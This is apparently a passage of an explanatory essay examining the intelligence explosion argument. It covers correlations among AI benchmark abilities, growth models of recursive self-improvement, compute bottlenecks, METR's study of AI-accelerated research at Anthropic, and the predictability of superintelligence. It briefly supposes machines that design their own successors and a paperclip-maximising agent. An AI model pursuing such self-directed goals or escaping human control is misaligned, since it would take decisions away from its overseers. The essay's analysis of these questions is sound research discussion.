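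Loose tracking is enough for his conclusion. The table shows what loose tracking allows by comparing four ways scientific ability (*H*) might depend on programming ability (*G*). In each case, people score 1 on both abilities, and each generation of machines is 10% better at programming than the last.

| Relationship | Science score when programming is 100 times better | Generations until science is 100 times better |
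|---|---|---|
| Proportional: *H* = *G* | 100 | 49 |
| Square root: *H* = √*G* | 10 | 97 |
| Logarithmic: *H* = 1 + log₁₀ *G* | 3 | 2,392 |
| Levelling off: *H* = 10*G* / (*G* + 9) | 9.2 | Never |

Only the proportional relationship counts as strict tracking. The square root and the logarithm count as loose tracking, because scientific ability eventually passes any level you choose. But with the logarithm, programming ability must increase by a factor of 10⁹⁹ before scientific ability increases 100-fold. No physical machine is likely to get that far, so loose tracking could hold without producing anything people would call an explosion in science.

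Even loose tracking fails when the relationship levels off, which might happen if science depended heavily on slow experiments. Better programming would help plan the experiments and analyse the results, but beyond some point it would make little difference.

We can't tell from the meanings of "programming" and "science" which relationship is right. Chalmers says that how far cognitive capacities correlate is "a substantive open question", and he warns that correlations found in people might not hold in machines. For example, people who are quick at arithmetic tend to be good at other mental tasks, but a pocket calculator is much quicker than any of them and can't do anything else.

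Chalmers weakens the premise in two ways. First, the correlation, like the proportionality thesis, need only hold within some class of machines. Second, *G* needn't correlate with *H* if it correlates with the ability to create systems with *H*. A system that is brilliant at programming but poor at science might still write a different program that is good at science. Chalmers makes the same point about happiness. Better designers probably won't be happier, but they might be better at creating happy systems, if they choose to.

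### Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Researchers can test part of this premise with a method from psychology, because they have run many AI models on the same benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor, *g*, lies behind all the scores. To measure the strength of such a factor, researchers find the single number per test-taker that best accounts for the differences in scores. If that number explained 100% of the variance, you could work out everyone's score on every test from it alone. In people it typically explains 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

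*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a stronger general factor in AI models than in people. Later studies cover newer models and other kinds of task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative work such as storytelling, and *Messier* (2026) covers agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

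| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| *Messier* | 55 | 5 groups of agent tasks | 54.8% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a similar figure, 79.4%, for recent frontier models. So a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at the others, as Chalmers's argument requires.

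Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 within a category, but it points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer tried to correct for this by subtracting the score expected of each model given its release date. The largest factor then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so most of the pattern remained.

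Chalmers's argument depends on each generation of AI getting better at science as it gets better at programming. So far, successive generations have improved at both, which is relevant evidence.

Ilić and Gignac suggest two mundane reasons why the factor is stronger in machines than in people. Models don't get tired or lose concentration, so their scores are more reliable, and the benchmarks covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human intelligence test. Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because that would require evidence from spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

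Researchers also disagree somewhat about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors among 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated only moderately with the other two (0.43 and 0.51).

A strong general factor can appear without a single ability behind the scores. If somebody rated cities on their hospitals, schools, public transport and restaurants, richer cities would probably do better on all of them. The ratings would show a general factor, but a mayor would still have to improve the hospitals and the buses separately. Psychologists disagree about what produces *g*. Some think it reflects a real property of the brain, while others think it appears because the tests draw on overlapping sets of many smaller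 abilities. So Hanson could accept every figure in the table and still say that there is no single component to improve that would raise intelligence as a whole.

### Uneven abilities

The general factor is weaker in some of the newer evidence. *Messier* covers programming, research, office work, operating a graphical interface and calling software functions, and finds that it takes three components to explain 80% of the variance. These tasks are closer than exam questions to the work an AI system would have to do to build its successor.

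Krakauer also compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers relied mainly on making models larger, the largest factor explained 92% of the variance. Among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, it explained 64%. But the later group had only four models, too few to establish a trend.

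Krakauer also sees specialisation in the correlations that remained after he removed the general factor from the five-benchmark scores. Most were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as evidence of trade-offs between groups of abilities. But the calculation would produce an average of about −0.25 even without trade-offs, because when five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. The positive correlations that remained, between advanced mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

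Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in models' benchmark scores and a much smaller one that was only borderline significant. The smaller one is named after Anthropic's Claude models, and models that score highly on it tend to be good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

Programming, the obvious candidate for *G*, may not be one ability either. *BenchScope* (2026) examined results on individual programming tasks. The largest component explained 50.5% of the variance on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software projects, but only 16.5% on BigCodeBench, a more varied collection. One of the smaller components in BigCodeBench separated collecting data from websites from analysing it. (Results on single tasks are noisier than averages over whole benchmarks, so one can't compare these percentages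 directly with those in the table.)

Average scores can also hide weaknesses that would be surprising in a person. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for pointless moves, such as reopening a box already found empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes. It scored 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Eleven people did about equally well with pictures and with text.

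In another test, which involves completing a pattern of shapes, the models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. But their combined score on all three tests correlated strongly with that average (0.86). These figures are rough because they come from only ten models, and newer models may not have the same weaknesses.

All these correlations come from systems that people built to be good at many things. Developers sell general-purpose models and test each new one on many benchmarks, so they notice if it gets better at programming and worse at science. A machine that designed its own successors might judge them by programming ability alone, and the correlation between programming and science could then weaken or disappear. Chalmers could reply that machines that good at programming could build a separate system for science,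 but they would need a reason to do it.

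## Would self-improvement speed up or fade out?

Chalmers's induction counts generations of machines, so it can't tell us how many years an intelligence explosion would take or whether it would slow down on the way. For that we need an equation that includes time. Bostrom offers a simple one in his 2014 book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to produce a given gain in the system's intelligence. If optimisation power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast.

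The equation can't be wrong, because we can always calculate recalcitrance by dividing the effort by the result. Any prediction has to come from a claim about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system becomes more intelligent.

### Three kinds of growth

Write *I* for the system's intelligence and *t* for time. Once a system contributes to its own design, the effort depends on *I*, and recalcitrance may depend on it too. Suppose that effort is proportional to *I* raised to some power *p*, and recalcitrance to *I* raised to some power *q*. Then, with *a* = *p* − *q*,

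d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵃ

where *c* is a positive constant that sets the overall pace. If *I* starts at 1, the solution is *I* = *e*^(*ct*) when *a* is 1, and *I* = [1 + (1 − *a*)*ct*]^(1/(1 − *a*)) otherwise. The table shows how long growth takes for four values of *a* when *c* is 1.

| *a* | Solution | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + *t* | 9 | 99 | 999 |
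| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| 1 | *e*^*t* | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

When *a* is below 1, percentage growth falls over time. With *a* = 0.5, intelligence grows at a rate of 100% per unit of time when *I* is 1, but only 10% when *I* is 100. The system still gains more points in each period than in the one before, so its growth is speeding up in absolute terms even though it is fading in percentage terms.

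When *a* is exactly 1, the percentage rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When *a* is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising and the solution reaches infinity in a finite time (*t* = 1 in the bottom row). Mathematicians call the case *a* = 2 hyperbolic growth. Nothing physical can become infinite, so if *a* is above 1, *a* must eventually fall.

Chalmers's examples fit the same equation. If each machine is 10% better than its designer and each generation takes two years, *a* is 1. If each machine also works twice as fast as its designer, *a* is about 8.3.

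The constant *c* also matters. Multiplying it by 20 divides every time in the table by 20, so a system with *a* = 0.5 would reach 100 in 0.9 units, slightly sooner than a system with *a* = 2 and the original *c*. Self-improvement that is bound to fade could therefore still far exceed human ability first.

The definition of superintelligence only sets a level that *I* has to reach, so it fixes neither number. Growth described by any of the four rows in the table could reach that level. The value of *a* can also change with the scale we use to measure intelligence. If we square every score, *a* = 2 becomes *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.5 becomes *a* = 0.75, though no such power can move *a* from one side of 1 to the other. Taking the logarithm of every score can change *a* more, from 1 to 0.

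### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, calls the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a system gains relative to the intelligence it uses to improve itself. A system can use its intelligence to get faster computers, more computers or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent.

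He introduces the idea with the first human-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While *k* was below 1, the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, which raised *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down.

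The arithmetic of a nuclear chain reaction also applies to self-improvement, though Yudkowsky stresses that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. Suppose each unit of improvement allows the system to find *k* more units. The total from one initial unit is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + … If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

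The reactor also shows why delays matter. Its neutron level took two minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before it can use its latest idea is like the slow reactor, while one that can rewrite its own software may be more like the fast one.

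Yudkowsky sets out three positions on the size of *k*:

- **Well below 1, an "intelligence fizzle".** Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If work *w* brings a return of log(*w*), then 100 units of work return about 4.61 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting that return raises it only to 4.65. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
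- **Slightly above 1, an "intelligence combustion".** The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would raise the growth rate gradually as it took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Well above 1, an "intelligence explosion".** Human evolution doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the previous step. People have also never been able to spend the profits of science on bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could.

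Yudkowsky defends the third position, but he admits in a footnote that this account of evolution is "incredibly oversimplified". Even a better account would only cover returns up to the human level, where the argument about AI begins. He mainly proposes that each side write down the curve it believes in and say which historical observations would refute it.

He also points out that a reactor can't work around a control rod, whereas an AI that runs short of something might look for a substitute or reorganise its work, as companies do. So we can't assume that whatever would stop a passive process would also stop an AI.

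### Thorstad's reasons to expect a slowdown

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence. But he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an exponential or faster rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He gives five reasons, some much stronger than others.

He begins by arguing that predicting machines will surpass us as we surpass mice is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. A period of rapid growth isn't enough, because rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion. This is a good reason not to assume that a trend will continue, but we can't use it to work out at what level AI would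 flatten out.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Similarly, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a trend known as Moore's law, but the industry had to increase its research effort about 18-fold to maintain that pace.

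Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept all of this. Thorstad is right that using AI researchers doesn't bring back the easy discoveries, but it might add many more researchers. The outcome depends on whether the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty, and the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold increase in research effort means that each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before.

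If every doubling had also doubled the amount of research at no extra cost, the next one would have taken about 57% as long, and progress would have accelerated sharply. This didn't happen because chips don't design their successors. The example shows only that an explosion is possible despite falling research productivity if the feedback is strong enough.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes ten times faster, but no more than that. This limit is real, but a tenfold speed-up would still compress ten years of progress into one. If later systems could make nine-tenths of the remainder instantaneous too, the limit would rise to a hundredfold.

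He also points to physical constraints. The smallest features of the best transistors are about ten atoms wide, packing more transistors onto a chip makes it overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Nobody in the debate thinks growth can continue forever, so the disagreement is about how much room is left. Software can also keep improving for a while without new chips.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The evidence from chess and Go is weak because it relies on Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. But he is right that transistor counts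 don't measure intelligence, and that defenders of an intelligence explosion should say how to measure it.

### Thorstad against Bostrom

Thorstad makes similar criticisms of Bostrom's growth model. If a system's contribution to its own design is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, but exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

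Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/*I*. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit the equation d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*, in which outside researchers keep working at a constant rate while the system adds effort in proportion to its intelligence.

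To support the assumption, Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says broadly matches Moore's law and advances in software. If so, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, since chip research grew 18-fold, and that doubling hardware doesn't double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

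The first half of this reply is weaker than Thorstad thinks. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement. While research effort grew 18-fold, the number of transistors the industry added to a chip each year grew about three million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. Recalcitrance rose 18-fold only if we count each doubling as one unit. The criticism therefore depends on the second half. If intelligence rises by a roughly equal amount each time hardware doubles, Thorstad is right, and Bostrom's equation gives slower-than-exponential growth. If intelligence rises in proportion to the hardware, Bostrom is nearly right.

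Thorstad also examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He finds it plausible that engineers could improve the first simulated brain, train a system on more text, or give it better hardware, but he thinks these improvements are too modest to support an explosion. Two other reasons are a single brilliant software insight and a point at which general reasoning takes over the work of improvement. Thorstad thinks these restate the hope of an explosion without evidence. Training on huge libraries of text did produce large gains, as Bostrom suggested, but they took years and a great deal of hardware, which is closer to Thorstad's picture than to a sudden leap.

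### Can a system think its way to better predictions?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries to show that recalcitrance would rise. He first points out that if both effort and recalcitrance increase in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, as in the top row of the earlier table. A system that is twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort against twice the resistance, so it improves no faster than before.

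To find out whether recalcitrance does rise, Benthall looks at one ability that nearly every other ability depends on, the ability to predict. He models a predictor with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*)

Here *P*(*H*) is the prior, or the probability that the system gives to a hypothesis *H* before it sees the data *D*, and *P*(*H*|*D*) is the probability it gives afterwards. There are four things such a system could improve:

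| What improves | Benthall's limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | No calculation is better than an exact one |
| Speed of the calculation | The maximum speed of the hardware |
| The prior | The system can't improve it intelligently without using data |
| The data | No fixed limit, but the system has to get data from outside |

Suppose, for example, that a system knows only that a coin landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and that it began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Its best estimate of the chance of heads is about 67%, give or take 13 percentage points. However intelligent the system is, it can't narrow that range by thinking. It needs data from more tosses, and after 1,000 the uncertainty would be only about 1.4 points.

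Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions explosively through changes to its algorithms alone. It would need better hardware and data, which may become harder to get as it improves. He acknowledges that this doesn't decisively rule out an explosion.

The main weakness is that a limit slows a system down only when the system is near it. Exact Bayesian calculation is impossible for most problems beyond a small size, so real systems use approximations, and we can't tell from the model how far these are from the best possible. One system can infer much more than another from the same data. Kepler, for example, worked out the shape of Mars's orbit from observations that other astronomers could have used.

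Some tasks also need little outside data. A mathematician can discover a proof without observing anything new, and software engineers can test a program as often as they like on their own computers. Benthall's argument is more persuasive for medicine, politics and other fields where evidence arrives slowly. Designing AI lies in between, because designers need experiments but can run them on computers.

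### Does AI research need more chips?

There is a narrower dispute about these experiments. Suppose AI systems take over AI research, so that a company suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. Progress should speed up if the researchers can make up for the shortage by thinking harder, but it may hardly change if they all have to wait for the same computers.

Economists describe the two cases with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It measures how easily one input can replace another. One common formula for research output, when labour *L* and computing power *C* have equal weight, is

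output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The table shows what happens to output in this formula if labour increases a thousandfold and computing power stays the same.

| σ | Effect of 1,000 times more labour |
|---|---|
| 2 | Output rises 266-fold |
| 1 | Output rises 32-fold |
| 0.5 | Output doubles, and can never do more than double |
| 0 | No change |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, is a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, using data on their research computing and wages. In the baseline model, computing power and researchers are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an acceleration. The second model accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing power as AI systems grow. In that model, σ is close to 0, so extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips.

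The two estimates imply nearly opposite futures, and it is hard to tell from the data which is right. Companies publish little about their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu had to construct their own measures of it and of wages. The choice between the estimates depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If an idea that works on a small model usually works on a large one, the first estimate is more relevant. Whitfill and Wu suggest randomised trials that vary how much computing power researchers get and measure what they achieve.

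*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms can directly help researchers find further algorithms. In the second, better algorithms can make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help with the research. Shortages of human labour or of computing power for experiments would weaken the second loop. A company could also lack the computing power to train its next model, even if it knew how to build it.

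*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better technology. The same chips can do more AI research, and fewer tasks remain that only people can do. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, η for the first and μ for the second. If μ is 0.5, for example, a 10% improvement in technology shrinks the share of human-only tasks by about 5%, say from 20% of the work to 19%. The second effect matters for Thorstad's bottleneck argument, in which the slow part of the process never shrinks.

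The paper also includes an effect that economists call stepping on toes. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The parameter λ measures this effect. With λ = 0.5, twice as much research produces about 1.4 times as much progress.

A simple model combines several of these quantities. Suppose that AI does all the research, that better technology increases the amount of research by the elasticity η, and that ideas become harder to find at a rate β. Then the exponent in the growth equation is

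*a* = 1 + λη − β

Growth is faster than exponential if λη is greater than β. The chip industry's figures correspond to a β of about 0.19. If software research were similar, with η = 1 and λ = 0.5, *a* would be about 1.3 and progress would accelerate. But nobody has established that software research is similar, and the formula leaves out the chips needed to run experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves them out too, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion.

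### How much AI already speeds up AI research

By late 2026 there was also some direct evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, study how quickly the company was improving its AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and also interviewed employees. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

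METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

Much of the evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's report, cited in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Unreleased models matter here because, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one sudden jump and no lasting change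 of pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.7.

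Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate: on average, they said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the whole company would move about twice as fast.

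The study has several weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check the most important reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing this evidence could give others "a road map" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

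The study doesn't measure the exponent *a* either. The index rises at a steady rate that about doubles once, around October 2025. An explosion would require the rate to keep increasing as each generation of models helped to build the next, and it would take several more measurements to see whether it does. Equal steps on the index might also represent unequal gains in intelligence.

METR looked for obstacles that might soon slow progress and saw no evidence of serious ones in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. People were still doing much of the work. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

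### What forecasters disagree about

The METR study helped change the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

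He also cites figures from the companies. By August, Claude was leading more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most heavily increased their daily use of AI coding work from about $1,000 at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. These figures show how much the companies rely on AI, but a company can spend more on AI without making proportionately more progress.

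Patel's main argument is based on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to go the same way, because it too rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields.

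In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which training method works best and have made a decade of progress without much new theory.

This is a reasonable reply, but the two fields also differ in how much computing power it takes to check a result. Checking a proof takes little, whereas testing whether a new training method works on the largest models can take an enormous amount. Patel's comparison is therefore most convincing if small experiments are a good guide to large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on that same assumption.

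Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he said that his main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity", an explosion in which AI systems keep finding ways to make better use of roughly the same chips and data. It requires the feedback to continue through many orders of magnitude before fading out, and Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that it would.

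Erdil put the probability at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises Erdil's figure as about 20% before 2029 and gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he isn't certain, and thinks weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of training data would then disappear fairly quickly.

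Erdil and Kokotajlo could both accept METR's estimate, since an AI that doubles the pace of research might or might not double it again. They also agree that even the lower probability is high enough to require serious preparation. Their forecasts for 2027 differ more clearly, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.

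## What could a superintelligence do, and what could it not do?

Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is about to play a lesser grandmaster. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that a weak player guessing either man's next move will pick whatever looks best to a weak player. So the belief that Kasparov is the better player predicts that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for him, but it doesn't help anyone guess his moves.

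Defining superintelligence by its performance lets us predict some outcomes without knowing how the system will achieve them. If a machine is far better at chess than the best human players, we can expect it to beat them, even if we don't know how it works or what moves it will play. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to curing diseases or winning elections.

### Predicting results without predicting moves

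Yudkowsky also imagines a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict any of the turns. To make that prediction, you have to believe that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city, and that the roads are open.

We can infer only planning ability, and perhaps some knowledge, from a definition of superintelligence. We need separate premises about the machine's goals and about whether the result is possible in the circumstances.

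One reader of the essay commented that a thermostat allows the same kind of prediction. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without predicting when the heating will come on. This is right, and it shows that the system doesn't need to be intelligent, as long as there is evidence that it reliably produces the result. Kasparov's past games provide that evidence. Nobody has such a record for a superintelligence, so the prediction has to rest on the definition instead, and it is only as good as the assumption that some machine meets that definition.

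*Vingean uncertainty*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, states that when we think about a sufficiently intelligent program, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. The article names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

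The article compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities. If you give 20 moves a 5% chance each, your prediction for that turn is the same for both programs, but you still expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose.

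You also interpret the two programs' surprising moves differently. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that the move probably has an advantage you missed, whereas you conclude that a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your belief about the result doesn't follow from your beliefs about individual moves, because you can't calculate all the ways the game might continue.

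### Errors that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency is a stronger version of this idea. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you in a domain if it never makes an error there that you can systematically predict.

A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if its beliefs are efficient, you can't know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. The article compares this to the share prices of large companies, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month.

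The other part concerns strategy. An efficient agent always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best plan you can think of. Suppose somebody predicts that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will follow plan X, and you think plan Y would make more. If the machine is efficient, it won't follow X unless Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks. This is a useful check on stories in which a superintelligence overlooks something an ordinary person spots in five minutes.

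However, a machine can meet the definition of superintelligence without being efficient. Suppose the best human forecasters of electricity demand are wrong by 10% on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while a machine's forecasts are always exactly 1% too high. The machine far outperforms the forecasters, but anyone who has seen its record can improve on its next forecast by taking off 1%.

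A reader of the Arbital article offered a short proof that a superintelligence's forecasts would have no errors that people could predict. Predicting the remaining error in its own forecasts is a task, so a superintelligence is by definition better at it than people are. It also won't knowingly keep a bias, so it will already have corrected any error that people could predict.

The first premise follows from a definition that covers every task, but not from Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains of interest. The second premise is empirical, because it depends on whether the machine looks for the error and thinks it worth correcting. The machine would probably find a constant 1% error quickly, but a bias it rarely had reason to check might last much longer.

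Another reader objected that hardly anything important depends on efficiency, because a machine could transform the economy, or be very dangerous, while still making some errors that people could predict. The reply in the same discussion was that efficiency is indeed often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. According to the article, efficient strategists are unknown outside very limited domains. When the article appeared, an ordinary player had no hope of spotting a mistake by a top chess program, but a grandmaster with hours to think might sometimes find one.

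### Is a superintelligence unpredictable?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a more sweeping conclusion from the definition. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is smarter than any person. (Definitional.)
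2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person can then make the same decisions.
4. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be as smart as it is. Suppose a chess computer announces each move an hour before playing it. A child could then predict every move and, by copying them in another game, play just as well. This wouldn't make the child a brilliant chess player, because the computer would still be choosing the moves. Engineers could similarly predict a program's behavior by running a second copy of it on the same inputs.

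Yampolskiy could reply that the person must make the prediction without such help. But a machine can also be smarter than people overall and still be no better than them at certain tasks. In some noughts and crosses positions, only one move avoids defeat, and anybody can predict that a good player will make it.

When a machine is better than people because it finds good moves that they can't find, they can't foresee all of those moves by thinking about the problem themselves. But they could still know a great deal about the machine. Yampolskiy accepts that people could make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

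He also suggests estimating how much a machine will surprise us from the difference between its intelligence and ours. This doesn't work as a general rule, because RandomBlue plays badly but is hard to predict, and a perfect player of noughts and crosses is easy to predict. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an AI less competent than a person might still be unpredictable if it searches options that people rarely consider.

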